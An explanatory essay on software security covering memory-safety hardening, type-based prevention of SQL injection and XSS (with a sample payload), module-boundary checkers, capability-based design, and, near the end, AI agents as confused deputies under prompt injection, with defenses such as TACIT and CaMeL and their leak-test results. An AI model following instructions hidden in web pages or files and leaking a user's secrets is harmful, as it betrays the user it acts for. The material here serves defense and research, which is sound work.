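If a program tries to read past the end of a list, an ordinary build may read whatever is in memory there. A hardened version of the library checks the position first and stops the program if it is out of range. Programmers can turn on this check with a build setting, without changing their code. The check takes a little time whenever the program uses a list, although the compiler can remove it where it can show that the position is valid. Rust does the same check by default.

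Stopping the program still interrupts its users, as Cloudflare's outage did, but that is much better than letting an attacker take over. Bounds checks also don't prevent use-after-free bugs. Checking every access in every program on Anthropic's list could have stopped at most 50 of the 65 memory errors. Many of those programs are in C, where code often reaches memory through addresses that don't record the length of the block, so no simple setting turns on bounds checks.

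The near-miss in CrabbyAVIF shows the value of run-time protection. Android's standard memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no code may access. The faulty code would have hit a guard page and crashed before it could damage other data. This made the flaw impossible to exploit on phones that use Scudo, but Google had not yet required all manufacturers to use it. The crash also helped engineers notice the bug, though more slowly than it should have, because the crash report didn't make clear that the code had run past a block.

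Sanitizers detect memory errors rather than contain them, by adding checks to a program that report each error as it happens. Programmers usually combine them with fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of random inputs. Full sanitizers make programs too slow and use too much memory for most products, so programmers run them mainly in testing. They can also report only the errors that some input triggers. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzing did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found severe flaws, some of them decades old, in projects that had undergone years of fuzzing.

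*Memory Error Detection in Security Testing* (2021) examined ten projects that used a static analyser. About 40% of the published vulnerabilities in the C and C++ projects were related to memory. The analyser may have detected only 2.5% of the vulnerabilities in Linux. Programmers took a median of 77 days to fix a warning about memory.

These protections also use memory and time whenever the software runs. Programs with weak memory safety often run in separate processes so that an attacker who takes over one can't reach the others, but each process needs its own memory. Android's engineers wrote the software for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio, in Rust and considered it safe enough to run inside an existing process. This saved several megabytes of memory and avoided some of the delay in passing messages between processes.

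Google is hardening its C++ while it moves to memory-safe languages, according to TechRadar's *Google says it has made big steps in improving memory safety*. This seems the most sensible policy for any team with a lot of C++, because hardening protects the old code immediately and writing new code in a memory-safe language keeps the problem from growing.

A complete rewrite is hard to justify. It is laborious and discards years of fixes for errors unrelated to memory, which programmers may then repeat. Until recently, it would also have mainly benefited the code with the fewest known flaws. The old bugs that surfaced in 2026 make rewriting more attractive for code that attackers can easily reach. Chromium's developers have already replaced the parts that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts from unknown websites. AI can help translate code, but Lbath and colleagues report that it had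 so far managed only programs of a few thousand lines.

A team that replaces only some components needs the old and new languages to work together, which can cause errors. In 2024, Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to improve how Rust and C++ work together.

### Turning injection into a compiler error

Programs in memory-safe languages still have serious vulnerabilities that don't involve memory safety. Mythos Preview and related models found a critical one in Ghost, a JavaScript publishing platform, that let anyone read its database without logging in. It was an injection flaw, in which a program puts a user's text into a command and the text changes what the command does. Anthropic's dashboard also lists injection flaws in Java, Go and PHP projects, and one in gitoxide, a Rust version of Git.

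Suppose the online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address:

```rust
let text = format!("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '{email}'");
database.run(&text);
```

The first line inserts the address into a query, which is a command for the database. If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as the address, the query selects every order in which the email is empty or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the shop shows the visitor everyone's orders. The compiler accepts the code because the query is still text.

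A common convention is to give the database the query and the user's values separately, with a question mark where each value belongs. The database then treats the value purely as data. Google's method, which it calls Safe Coding, makes the convention compulsory by giving queries their own type:

```rust
pub struct Query { text: &'static str }

impl Query {
    pub fn new(text: &'static str) -> Query { Query { text } }
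}

pub fn run(query: Query, values: &[&str]) -> Orders
```

The type `&'static str` means text that stays valid for as long as the program runs. Text that a programmer writes directly in the code meets this condition, but text that the program assembles from a customer's input normally doesn't. The field `text` is private, so other modules can create a `Query` only through `new`. The vulnerable version no longer compiles:

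```rust
let text = format!("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '{email}'");
run(Query::new(&text), &[]);   // compiler error

run(Query::new("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?"), &[email]);
```

The last line compiles, but the visitor's trick fails because the database looks for a customer whose address is literally `' OR '1'='1`. The type check enforces what Spolsky's naming convention left to readers, who had to notice the prefix `us` on unsafe text. A programmer can still bypass the type check by calling `leak`, which keeps assembled text in memory permanently, but that call is easy to search for and a linter can block it.

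A page that lets customers sort their orders by price or date can't rely on constant text alone. It has to build part of the query, because a question mark can stand for a value but not for a column name. One of the flaws on Anthropic's list, in the health information system DHIS2, involved a column name that the program inserted without quoting. The safe solution is to put a small function, called a builder, inside the protected module. It accepts only a `Price` or `Date` option and adds the matching constant text. As with the money types, reviewers then need to check only the protected module.

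The same method works for web pages. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker puts code into text such as a product review, and the browser of everyone who reads the review runs it. If safe HTML (HTML is the language of web pages) has its own type, a customer's text can become HTML only through a function that makes special characters harmless. For example, the function replaces `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a plain "less than" sign.

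JavaScript has no compiler to reject the wrong type, so browsers offer Trusted Types. A website can tell the browser to refuse ordinary text in dangerous operations, such as replacing part of a page's HTML, and to accept only special values from functions that the site's programmers have registered. This is structural enforcement because the browser blocks the operation, but the check happens while the page runs, so a missed case appears as a broken feature instead of a compiler error.

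Google's 2024 post on Android credits Safe Coding with "remarkable success" in eliminating XSS and similar classes of vulnerability. It gives no numbers for this claim, which is therefore harder to assess than the Android figures. Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) also cites the company's long experience with classes of vulnerability that were once as common as memory errors. The potential benefit for ordinary web software is large. Mosk notes that about a third of the vulnerabilities outside the Chinese firms and the companies with early access to Mythos Preview came from three organisations that catalogue flaws in WordPress plugins and small web applications. Most of these were injection flaws.

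Safe types depend on the code that produces them. TYPO3, a system for managing websites, has a component that removes dangerous parts from HTML, and Anthropic's models found a way to get an attack past it. Every page that relied on the component was potentially exposed, but one correction could protect them all. As with a payment function that accepts bare numbers, the types don't help if the shop's database library still offers its original query function, which accepts any text. The team has to convert the existing calls to the new type and then stop other modules from importing the old function.

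## Does enforcing module boundaries keep a design intact?

A dependency rule specifies which parts of a program may import or call which others, such as a rule that only the database module may import the old query function. Programmers sometimes write these rules for security, but more often to keep a program easy to change. A machine can check whether code follows a dependency rule, but not whether the boundary is in a sensible place.

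### Hiding decisions that may change

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, advised programmers to start by listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change. Each module should then hide one of those decisions from the others. Parnas's example is a program that indexes titles. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, then sorts all the resulting lines alphabetically. *Pride and Prejudice* produces three lines:

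- and Prejudice Pride
- Prejudice Pride and
- Pride and Prejudice

Parnas expected most programmers to write one module each for input, shifting, alphabetising and output, plus a small one to run the others in order. In that design, the modules share the stored titles, so they all depend on details such as storing four characters in each unit of memory. In Parnas's own design, only a line storage module depends on how the program stores titles. The others call functions such as `CHAR(r, w, c)`, which returns character c of word w in line r.

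Parnas compared the designs by asking which modules a programmer would have to edit after five plausible changes:

| Change | One module per step | One module per hidden decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New input format | Input | Input |
| Titles no longer all kept in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Characters packed differently | Every module | Line storage |
| Shifted lines stored in full, not as an index | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
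| Lines sorted gradually, not all at once | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

The two designs could produce the same running program, so only people who read or change the code benefit. Parnas offered a worked example rather than a measurement, and the comparison depends on guessing the likely changes correctly. Even Parnas's design revealed too much to the other modules, because it specified a particular order for the shifted lines, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted.

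The design also works only while every programmer follows it. If one programmer reads the stored titles directly, perhaps to save time, a change to the packing will break that code too.

### From private fields to separate processes

Suppose the online shop has three modules: `pages` builds web pages, `orders` applies the shop's rules, and `storage` reads and writes the database. The team wants `pages` to access the database through `orders`, so they can change the database without editing every page.

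In Java, a programmer can mark a function or variable as `private`, which stops code outside its class (a unit of related data and functions) from using it by name. Package visibility does the same for a group of classes. Neither is enough here, because `orders` has to use `storage` from another package. Once the programmer makes `storage` public for `orders`, `pages` can use it too.

An import checker can distinguish between the two. ArchUnit, a checker for Java, lets the team write the rule as a test:

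```java
@ArchTest
static final ArchRule pagesAvoidStorage =
    noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..pages..")
        .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..storage..");
```

ArchUnit reads the compiled program and collects the dependencies between its classes. The test fails if any class in `pages` depends directly on one in `storage`, but allows indirect dependencies through `orders`. If the test is a required CI check, a violation blocks the merge, although a programmer could bypass it by deleting the test in the same change if the reviewer doesn't notice.

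Some build systems, which compile a program from its parts, enforce similar rules earlier. In Bazel, the build file for `storage` can list `orders` as the only module allowed to depend on it, and a build with a forbidden dependency fails. Java's module system, added in version 9, can also make a package available to only one named module. Java enforces this at compile time and at run time, so it normally also stops code that looks up a class by name while the program runs.

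The strongest separation is to run `pages` and `storage` as different processes, so that `pages` can only send requests to `storage`. But requests are slower than function calls, and programmers have to handle the ones that fail. Separate processes also don't help if both read the same database tables, because a change to the tables can still break both. A module that can't import `storage` may still be able to open the database directly, since import rules don't restrict file or network access.

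### Erosion and reflexion models

Without such checks, a program tends to drift from its planned structure, which researchers call architectural erosion. Pinto, Terra and colleagues (2017) collect examples in *Introducing an Architectural Conformance Process in Continuous Integration*. One team found almost 5,000 violations in software for portable measuring devices after three years without a checker. Restoring the original structure of a large banking program took an estimated 2,100 person-days.

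A reflexion model shows where a program has drifted. An architect draws the intended modules as boxes, with arrows for the allowed dependencies, and assigns each part of the code to a box. A tool then extracts the real dependencies and compares them with the arrows. Suppose the shop's architect draws arrows from `pages` to `orders` and from `orders` to `storage`, but the programmers took a shortcut:

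| Dependency | In the drawing | In the code | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `pages` → `orders` | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| `pages` → `storage` | No | Yes | Divergence |
| `orders` → `storage` | Yes | No | Absence |

The divergence is the violation. An absence may only mean that nobody has written that part yet.

Buckley, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, tested whether this information leads people to fix anything. They watched experienced developers, most of them architects, build reflexion models of five systems at four financial companies, the largest with about 2.2 million lines. Four to seven months later, participants reported that fewer than half of the violations were gone. Two of the five participants had removed none, and nobody planned to deal with the rest. They said they lacked the time, new features came first,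 and the violations were too deeply embedded.

Even when violations disappeared, the code usually had not improved. Three participants changed the drawing, and only one changed the program, by redirecting some calls to an existing interface. Some changes to the drawing were reasonable. For example, one architect wanted all calls to go through official interfaces, but redrew the model to allow shortcuts after the team said the restriction would badly slow the system down.

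The study had only five participants, and it tested reporting rather than enforcement. Similarly, developers at Facebook ignored nightly reports about old code. Buckley and colleagues also describe an earlier project at IBM, in which two years of periodic reports led to no fixes. Another company reduced its violations over time, but it had a formal process for removing them.

### Checks that block the merge

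Pinto and colleagues tested a stricter arrangement in a Java web application for controlling remote cameras. Their tool checked dependency rules in CI and blocked merges of code that broke them. The rules are short. For example, `View cannot-access Model` stops the code that displays data from using the code that stores it. The team started with eight rules and introduced 44 in total over six releases. The tool found 42 violations, and the team dealt with all of them before the next release, usually on the same day. The last release had no violations.

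This result is much better than that of reflexion models, but blocking the merge was not the only difference. The program had fewer than 14,000 lines and three developers. One of them both wrote the rules and fixed the violations, so nobody had to persuade a busy colleague to fix them. The team also added rules gradually, which kept the number of violations manageable. Without a similar project that only received warnings, we can't tell how much the blocking contributed.

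Some of the rules were also poor. One allowed service classes to depend only on controllers, which accidentally banned Java's standard library and produced many errors. The developer deleted it. After the last release, a review reduced the 44 rules to 14 by merging similar ones and removing some that had nothing to do with the program's structure.

*Architecture violations detection and visualization in the continuous integration pipeline* (2021) reports that the density of violations fell over time in all 20 projects in a software development course. This is encouraging, but density can fall because students add clean code, even if all the old violations remain.

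### Rules that were broken from the start

Teams now also write dependency rules for coding agents. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, searched the context files of 3,346 open-source projects for such rules. About half of the rules couldn't be checked, for example because they named parts of the program that didn't match any folder. That left 184 rules in 115 projects. A program compared these with the import statements in the code, and people reviewed the apparent violations.

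Of the 184 rules, 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The true share is probably higher. The researchers examined 40 rules that seemed to hold and found violations the program had missed in five of them. At that rate, about 16 of the 129 rules that seemed to hold are broken, which would bring the share to roughly a quarter.

In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first context file. The teams seem to have written down the structure they wanted. One project told agents not to import the Go library `encoding/json` in business code, which already imported it in 107 places, and the number was still 107 at the end of the study. Another project banned an interface library that it was "actively removing", and forbidden imports there fell from 132 to 74. The median observation period was only 67 days per file,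 so other teams may also have been making slow progress.

A rule like this gives an agent conflicting information, because the text forbids something the surrounding code does many times. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating that the rule is a goal and listing the current exceptions. A checker can use the same list to ignore the 107 existing imports and block any new ones, so the team can enforce the rule before it has cleaned up the old code.

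Ghimire and Damian also compared 7,480 later commits that could have broken a rule. They confirmed new violations in 5 of the 1,728 commits with signs of an agent's involvement (0.29%) and in 9 of the other 5,752 (0.16%). New violations were rare in both groups, and the difference is not statistically significant. If agents had no effect, about three of the 14 violations would be expected in the first group, and chance alone would produce five or more there about 20% of the time. Some of the other commits probably also involved agents that left no trace, which would hide part of any difference. Ghimire and Damian estimate that they would need about 54,000 commits to detect a difference of this size reliably.

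### Dependencies that a checker can't see

Import checkers miss some dependencies. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues, 2016) tested ten tools on Java code containing 34 types of dependency. According to Ghimire and Damian, the tools reported 77% of the dependencies on average.

A forbidden link between two modules often involves several dependencies, and a checker needs to find only one of them to catch the link. But checkers tend to miss particular kinds of dependency every time, so a checker will miss the whole link if all its dependencies are of a kind it can't detect. If the checker instead missed 23% of dependencies independently, a link with three dependencies would escape with a probability of 0.23³, or about 1.2%.

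Programs can also connect modules without any import, for example through a configuration file that names the modules to load at startup. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) generated small programs to test how well AI models map a codebase, and about a third of the dependencies could not be found by following imports. Sapunov included these connections deliberately to make the test harder, so the share in ordinary programs may be quite different. The best of six models, all since superseded, found about 60% of the dependencies in 20 steps. It found 69% of the imports but only 15% of the function calls between modules that had no matching import.

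Shopify, which provides software for online shops, learned how much a checker can miss when it tried to run one module by itself. In 2020 it released a checker called Packwerk, explaining that its main program has millions of lines of Ruby, a language with few built-in ways to enforce boundaries. Programmers sort files into packages and state which packages each one may depend on, and Packwerk reports references that break those rules. It can also put existing violations on a to-do list so that it reports only new ones.

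According to Shopify's *A Packwerk Retrospective* (2024), the Packwerk team moved the program's most basic code into a new package that was supposed to depend on nothing else. After removing every violation Packwerk reported, they loaded the package alone, and it didn't work. Some of its dependencies were in startup files, and others involved code that the program loaded in a way Packwerk didn't track. After the team fixed those, the package's tests revealed more. The project took many months. Shopify now runs those tests in CI with only that package loaded, which can catch hidden dependencies that an import checker misses, if a test uses them.

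### Boundaries in the wrong place

Shopify's larger problem was that many of its boundaries did not fit the program. Years earlier, it had divided the code into a few dozen areas of commerce, such as "Delivery" and "Checkouts". This helped assign work to teams, but the code often needed things from several areas at once. Packwerk's enormous to-do lists grew with every new feature. Hardly anyone noticed for years that a bug in Packwerk left finished lists in place, and Shopify concluded that its team was probably the first anywhere to finish one.

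Class names were often misleading. A class called "shop billing settings" went into the billing package, but it also recorded whether a shop was fraudulent, which the program has to check before it handles any request. Nearly every use of that information outside the package would have counted as a violation. The best solution was to move the class to the base of the program, where everything could use it, rather than waste effort rewriting the code that used it.

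When a boundary is wrong, enforcing it can make the code worse. A programmer can satisfy the checker by passing a reference through intermediate code instead of naming the other package directly. The violation disappears, but the next reader has to work out where the reference came from. Shopify says such changes often made its code harder to understand, even in the project that succeeded. If the boundary is moved later, programmers may have spent months separating code that now belongs together.

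Packwerk could also check privacy, by allowing other packages to use only the code in a package's public folder. Shopify ended up with large amounts of poorly documented code in those folders that nobody had meant to make public. Developers also concentrated on designing these public interfaces and paid less attention to whether one package should depend on another. Parnas had treated these as separate questions, since a program can hide its decisions well without having clear layers, and vice versa.

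Shopify removed the privacy check from Packwerk in version 3.0, but it is still available as an extension. *A How-To Guide to Ruby Packs*, from the payroll software company Gusto, recommends using the check only for packages that should have a clear public interface, and fixing most or all of the violations before turning it on for everyone. This avoids some of Shopify's trouble, though the team still has to recognise which boundaries are good.

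Shopify still divides work between teams by area of commerce, but each area can now contain several smaller packages that follow how the code runs. It has discussed removing Packwerk, but as of 2024 it still used the tool. Packwerk had been valuable for keeping new dependencies out of the program's base layer, the one part where everyone could see which way the dependencies should go.

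## What can capability-based design prevent?

Import rules don't stop the shop's `pages` module from opening the database file directly. On most computers, a program may open any file that the person running it may open, and every module and imported package in the program shares that right. This is ambient authority, meaning rights that code has because of who runs it, without being given them explicitly. Capability-based design removes ambient authority by letting code use a file or network connection only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names the resource and gives the right to use it.

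Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a design for computers that run programs for several people at once. Each running computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a block of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, for example R for reading or RW for reading and writing. The program refers to a capability by its position in the list, so it can't name or reach an object that isn't listed. Only the core of the operating system can change the list.

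### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It happened in about 1977:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded which language features people used in a file there, (SYSX)STAT.
2. So that the compiler could write to this file, Tymshare gave it the right to write to any file in SYSX.
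3. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.
4. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output by giving it the name of a file. One user gave it the name (SYSX)BILL.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to write to the file. The compiler had that right, so the operating system agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

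Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had some rights from the user and others from Tymshare, but no way to specify which to use for a particular request.

Checking the file name inside the compiler would not have worked well. Banning writes to all of SYSX would have blocked people who were entitled to write there. If the compiler had protected only (SYSX)BILL, other sensitive files would have remained exposed, and programmers would have had to update the compiler whenever somebody added one. Tymshare instead added an operation that let a program choose which of its two sources of rights to use. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the operation didn't cover rights to things other than files.

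An access list, which records who may use a particular file, would have prevented only part of the damage. Tymshare could have protected the billing records by putting the compiler on the list for (SYSX)STAT but not on the list for (SYSX)BILL. A user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the file for debugging output and destroyed the statistics. The compiler has to be on that file's list to save statistics, and the operating system receives the same request whether the compiler is saving statistics or a user's debugging output. If the system also required the user to be on the list, the compiler could no longer save statistics while working for ordinary users.

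In a capability-based design, Tymshare would install the compiler with a capability to the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would pass it a capability to the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability to the billing records can't pass one, so the attack fails without any check in the compiler.

The compiler's programmers could still mix up the two capabilities and write debugging output to the statistics file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) acknowledges that no security model stops people from writing bad programs. But capabilities let the programmers keep each access right together with its purpose, which was impossible with ambient authority.

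Ordinary systems already use something similar in places. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The command `cp a.txt b.txt` gives `cp` two file names, so `cp` needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < a.txt > b.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and gives `cat` direct access to them. `cat` could do this job with no other rights, although Unix gives it all of the user's rights.

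### Confining an imported package

The object-capability model applies the same idea to the objects inside a program. Code can get a reference to an object in only four ways:

- It had the reference when the program started.
- It created the object.
- It received the reference from its own creator when it was created.
- Other code that could already reach both of them passed it the reference.

Miller and Shapiro summarise these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". The Spritely Institute's *The Heart of Spritely* has a plainer slogan, "If you don't have it, you can't use it."

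Suppose the shop imports a package that lays out receipts, and an attacker adds code to the package that sends customers' orders to another computer. In Rust, as in most languages, any package can open a network connection through the standard library. In an imaginary version of Rust that followed the four rules, the program would receive its network access as a value:

```rust
fn main(network: Network) {
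    let payments = Payments::new(network);
    let order = payments.next_order();
    let receipt = receipts::layout(&order.items, order.total);
}
```

Only `main` receives network access when the program starts. The receipt package can't create a `Network` for itself, and `main` passes it only a list of items and a total, so the attacker's code has no connection to use. If `main` also passed it `payments`, the package might reach the network through `payments`. A reviewer can find out whether the package can use the network by checking what the shop's own code passes to it, without reading the package.

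The package can still do harm. It could print the wrong total, run forever, or add a fraudulent web address to a receipt that the shop then emails to a customer. Miller and Shapiro distinguish between permission, which covers the objects that code can use directly, and authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other code. The receipt package has no permission to send email, but it has some authority over the content of the shop's emails.

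These rules hold only if the language has no way around them. Miller and Shapiro exclude C++ because a C++ program can turn any number into a memory address. They exclude Java because its global variables let objects exchange references without passing them in a call.

### What working systems enforce

Several systems enforce capabilities outside the programming language. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof that its code matches its specification. A process on seL4 can use memory or send a message to another process only through a capability. The kernel doesn't control what happens inside a process, so a malicious package would have all the capabilities of the program that imported it.

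Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a version of Unix. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then switches permanently to a restricted mode. After that, it can't open anything by a system-wide name and can use only what it already holds or what another process passes to it. This suits programs that read untrusted data, because an attacker who takes one over gets access to very little. But Capsicum protects only programs whose developers chose to use it.

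CHERI is a processor design that protects memory. It stores the limits of a block of memory with each address that points into it. If a program tries to read or write past the end of the block, the processor stops it. A hidden marker on each genuine address prevents the program from forging one. C programs often need only small changes to run on CHERI, but CHERI requires new chips, and it needs additional software to stop use-after-free bugs.

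WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that can run on many kinds of computer. A WebAssembly module starts with no access to files or the network and can call only the functions that its host supplies. Through WASI, the standard system interface, the host can give a module access to one folder without exposing the rest of the disk. All packages compiled into the same module share its access, so the shop would have to put the receipt package in its own module to confine it.

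### Taking access back and keeping it in

A program that grants a capability can cut off the access later if it plans ahead. Critics have argued that nobody can take a capability back, and Miller and colleagues accept that if a shop gives a courier company's module a reference to its address book, it can't reach into the module and delete the reference. But they point out that the shop can instead give the module a reference only to a forwarder, a small object that passes each request on to the address book. When the contract ends, the shop switches the forwarder off. The module still has its reference, but its requests no longer reach the address book. This also cuts off any other code that the module shared the reference with. David Redell described the technique in 1974.

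The shop can take access back with a forwarder, but an access list makes this easier. An administrator can remove a name from a list at any time, while the shop has to set up the forwarder before it shares the address book. Forwarders can also make investigations harder. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. A list of direct references to the address book would include the forwarder but not the courier.

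Some capability systems avoid these problems by supporting removal directly. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 book on capability systems, describes an operation in Dennis and Van Horn's design that deletes a capability from a subordinate computation's capability list. seL4 can delete every capability derived from a given one.

A second objection is that capabilities spread too easily to keep secrets in. In 1984, Earl Boebert described an attack on a system with a public folder and a secret one. A program that handles secrets may read the public folder but must not write to it, because it could leak them. An accomplice with a capability to write to the public folder stores a copy of that capability there. The program that handles secrets reads the copy and can then use it to write secrets into the public folder.

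Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's attack works only if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data. Nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, including KeyKOS, an operating system that Hardy helped design. Such a system can let the secret program read data from the public folder without letting it pick up capabilities there. This seems a good answer, and researchers have since proved formally that systems which control data and capabilities separately can confine secrets. But Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, through which a program leaks information indirectly, for example by varying how long it takes to respond.

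### Why few programmers use capabilities

If a function deep inside the shop's program needs the network, every function on the way to it has to accept the network capability and pass it on. Converting an old program can mean changing a large part of its code. Miller and Shapiro argue that the rules match good programming practice and that programs end up with fewer rights "mostly" naturally. Hardy reports that the capability systems he worked on were fast, and that they were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. Both accounts come from enthusiasts building new systems, and neither measures how much work it takes to convert an old one.

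Miller and colleagues blame slow adoption partly on the mistaken beliefs about revocation and confinement. Habitat Chronicles (2017) cites a different obstacle, that most explanations of capabilities are very long, very old or tied to a particular language or system. Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, was more dismissive. In a message that Meijer (2015) quoted on a cryptography mailing list, he argued that anyone can appear to demolish myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that need not work in practice.

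Gutmann's criticism is unfair about revocation and confinement, since working systems such as KeyKOS achieved both. It is stronger on adoption, because existing programs expect ambient authority, and Hardy himself warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Capsicum and WebAssembly suggest that teams can at least confine one program at a time. No figures comparable to Android's for memory-safe languages show how many attacks capabilities prevent in ordinary use.

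### Agents that handle secrets

An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy. It acts with its user's rights, but it reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text, such as a command to send a customer list to an outside address. A model may follow these instructions because it receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same form.

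To prevent leaks, the shop needs to control where information goes as well as which files and connections its agent can use. Suppose the agent is allowed to read a private contract and to send text to the company that hosts its model. It could then leak the contract by reading it and sending the text to that company.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, do this with types. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write short programs in Scala and runs each one only if the compiler accepts it. An experimental feature of Scala records in a function's type which capabilities it uses. A function of type `String ->{f} String` takes text, returns text, and may use the file `f`. A function of type `String -> String` uses no capabilities, so it can't write to a file, open a connection or print anything. Odersky and colleagues call such a function pure.

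TACIT wraps secret text in a type called `Classified`. To work on the text, the agent has to pass a function to `map`, which accepts only pure functions:

```scala
val contract: Classified[String] = readClassified("contract.txt")

contract.map(text => text.length)                  // accepted
contract.map(text => { f.write(text); "done" })    // compiler error
```

The first call returns the contract's length, which is also wrapped. The compiler rejects the second call because its function uses `f`. If the agent prints a wrapped value, it receives only `Classified(****)`, while the real value appears on the user's screen. The agent can also send the contract to a separate, trusted model on the user's own computer and get back a wrapped summary. The hosted model can therefore organise the work without access to the contract.

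Some Scala features, such as unchecked type conversions, could make the compiler stop tracking a capability. TACIT bans these features in the agent's code.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project that contained passwords, a database and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks, such as summarising an incident report, with ten prompt injections, which made 120 trials. Another 11 trials asked for secrets outright or used a false story, such as an administrator dealing with an emergency. They ran everything with and without the `Classified` type, using two models that newer ones have since replaced. The number of trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output was:

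| Model | Trials | Leaks with types | Leaks without types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 tasks with injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 tasks with injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

The types seem to have prevented 13 leaks in 262 trials, ten of them in the 22 malicious requests. The injections were a weak test, because 237 of the 240 failed even without the types. By itself, a result of no leaks in 262 trials would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%. The design is stronger evidence, because a sound type system would block these leaks however clever the attacker was. Researchers have computer-checked proofs that the basic method of tracking capabilities is sound, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that the restricted version of Scala they use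 provides every guarantee they claim for it.

The types did not reduce the agents' ability to complete ordinary tasks. Claude completed 99.2% of these tasks with the types and 83.3% without them, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with them and 88.3% without. Claude's lower score without types may be an artifact of the setup, because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

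Odersky and colleagues also compared agents that wrote typed Scala with agents that called tools in the usual way. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. On 300 real programming problems, MiniMax solved 125 with Scala and 130 without it. The compiler rejected some programs, but in the customer service tests at most 8% needed another attempt.

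TACIT protects only information that somebody has marked as secret. If the shop leaves a password in an ordinary file, the agent can read it and send it to the hosted model. The agent can also leak information slowly through timing, for example by making a calculation take longer when a secret begins with a particular letter. If the agent is allowed to start other programs, the types don't apply inside them, so the user has to restrict which ones it can start. The types also don't check whether the agent's answer is correct.

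### Separating the plan from the data

TACIT lets the agent read untrusted text that isn't secret, and that text can change what the agent decides to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. That model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from emails and documents but can't use any tools.

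Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The first model writes a program that finds the meeting notes, has the second model extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. An injection in the notes can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program before the second model read them. But it can change the values the second model extracts, for instance by giving the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

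CaMeL tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks these records against a policy, such as a rule that a document may go only to people who already have access to it. If the policy doesn't allow the action, CaMeL can block it or ask the user. TACIT controls secrets in a similar way, but it checks the code before the program runs instead of tracking the data during the run.

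People have to write CaMeL's policies, and a loose policy could still let the attacker's address through. If a policy requires approval too often, users may start agreeing without reading the requests. CaMeL also can't stop an injection from making a summary misleading, because writing a false summary requires no forbidden action. Like TACIT, it can leak information through timing.

Odersky and colleagues add that CaMeL loses track of a secret once its text enters a model's conversation, and that CaMeL programs can't define their own functions. They are a rival team, but the second restriction does make some programs harder to write.

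### Checking each action before it runs

In TACIT, the agent submits complete programs to a separate checker. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, from the same laboratory, instead let a programmer leave gaps in an ordinary Scala program for a model to fill while the program runs. Each gap states the type of result it needs:

```scala
var stock: Int = 5
val left: Int = agent("sell one copy and return the new stock")
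```

When the program reaches the second line, a model writes code for the gap. Suppose it writes this:

```scala
stock -= 1
s"$stock left"
```

The first line reduces the stock, but the second produces text where the gap needs a whole number. LACUNA compiles the code in place before running any of it, so it rejects both lines and `stock` is still 5. The model receives the compiler's error and tries again. In Python, the first line would have run before anything detected the error, and a second attempt might have sold another copy.

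This protection ends once the code compiles. If a program that compiles charges a customer's card and then fails because the network is down, the charge remains. The program can also sell the wrong book, since the wrong book still has the right type.

The generated code in a gap can use only the variables and functions available at that point in the program. With capability tracking turned on, those variables and functions also determine which files and connections the code can reach. Programmers also need to turn on Scala's safe mode, because otherwise the code can bypass the checks by starting an outside program or looking up functions by name at runtime.

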